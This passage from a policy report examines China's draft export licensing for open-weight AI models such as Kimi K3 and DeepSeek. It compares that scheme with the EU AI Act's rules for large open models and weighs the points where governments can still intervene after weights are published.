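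Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is also exempt. This protects everyone who has downloaded K3 and means China isn't trying to recall anything already released. But the exemption cannot cover a new model's first release, because the model isn't public until its developer publishes it.

The ministries propose "automatic licences" for open-source exports, which could go ahead upon registration, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by Global Times. The same treatment would apply to data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and to research that uses foreign resources. Akin lists automatic licences only for the restricted technologies, so a developer whose model crossed the threshold for malicious code could not get one.

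#### Was the rule final by December?

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 20 November, Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal with an unsettled scope, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The registration duty remained in force. No company appears to have said publicly that it registered a model, and the ministry has not published a list.

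Kimi K3.1 Pro is well above the proposed size limit, but Moonshot published its weights on schedule in early November, while the registration duty was in force. Either the company registered without delaying the release, or it did not think an open release required registration.

### Paperwork or a brake on openness?

The ministry presents the controls as narrow, saying they will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control while supporting open-source development. Colville, an analyst at an Australian think tank, agrees that monitoring seems to be the priority for now, since open models are part of the leadership's strategy. The release of K3.1 Pro supports this reading, as does DeepSeek's publication, four days after the announcement, of DeepInfer, a system that makes models run more efficiently.

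The length of the wait for a licence would show whether this reading is right. China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, but Colville reports that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A wait that long would hardly slow Moonshot, which already takes almost as long to publish a model's weights after launching it. It would matter more to DeepSeek, which published R1 on the day it announced the model.

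Colville also sees the case for the other reading. Once a company has to ask permission, officials can delay the answer, and the draft is vague enough to cover almost any advanced release. China caused worldwide shortages of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary export licences slowly. The ministry could do the same to a model during a dispute with Washington, without changing the rule. The Straits Times expects the proposal to hamper developers because they are building ever larger models. Alibaba, for example, has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

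Some companies may hold models back before anyone refuses them a licence. Alibaba's unpublished flagship and Moonshot's removal of hacking data, both described earlier, may be examples. ChinaTalk points out that developers also have an incentive to publish early, because anything they publish before the catalogue takes effect will be exempt.

The evidence so far suggests that the draft would mainly add paperwork for general models. It already constrains models with strong hacking abilities, because it would prohibit the most dangerous ones. Its effect on other models will depend on how officials use their discretion, which could change much faster than the text. Gradient Flow advises companies that depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup supplier.

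### How the EU treats large open models

The European Union's AI Act regulates models according to their risk and does not single out Chinese ones. Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties for models with a free and open-source licence and public weights and architecture, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

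The exemption from documentation ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

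DeepSeek V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European computing threshold. K3 would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. The largest Chinese models, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, are above the European threshold but far below the Chinese one.

The licence can also matter. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a licence does not count as free and open-source if it limits use by the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. DeepSeek's MIT licence clearly qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for K3 probably does not, because it requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement.

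Rules are harder to enforce once a model's weights are public. The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but this doesn't remove copies already on private servers. A Chinese company with few European customers also has less to lose than OpenAI or Google. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release the weights of advanced models. It proposes basing each model's degree of openness on a rigorous assessment of its risks.

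### Where can a state still act?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right points. The table compares the main points where a government can intervene.

| Point of control | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
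|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limits the size of the model a developer can train | Limits how many copies people can run, and slows the next model |
| Training | Can require safety tests or the removal of dangerous data | Affects only the next model |
| Publication | Can delay or forbid the release | Affects only later versions |
| Hosting | Can stop a developer's service, as in June 2026 | Reaches companies that rent out the model under the state's laws |
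| Use | Can ban a model in agencies or sensitive industries | Still works for organisations that obey the law and know what they run |

Chip controls can still limit some uses of a large model after its release because the model can't run without hardware. Congress was close to tightening the controls in early December, when negotiators agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but one compressed copy of K3 runs on eight, about 1 percent of the limit in the November rule on rented computing power. Chip controls can keep a company from training K3's successor or serving millions of users, but they are a poor way to stop a small group from running a model that is already public.

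Publication is the last point at which a government can affect every future user of a model. Only Beijing can intervene at that point for Chinese weights. Washington could do so for American models but has chosen not to. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the US export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. A government could require a licence before publication, as China now proposes, but this would delay every open release above the licensing threshold, including harmless ones.

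Once a Chinese model has been released, Washington can control its use most effectively through hosting companies, because most users of large models rent access to them. It could require American hosts of the most dangerous models, from any country, to check their customers and watch for attacks. It could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to stop offering the model files, though copies would remain on sites abroad. Banning American companies from hosting any Chinese models could backfire, because some customers would switch to the developers' own services and send their data to China.

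Rules on the use of open-weight models affect fewer attackers than other controls do. They make sense for a ministry or a power company, which can list the models it runs and has strong reasons to avoid hidden flaws. But they depend on suppliers disclosing which models their products are built on, and Anysphere's customers learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after it was on sale.
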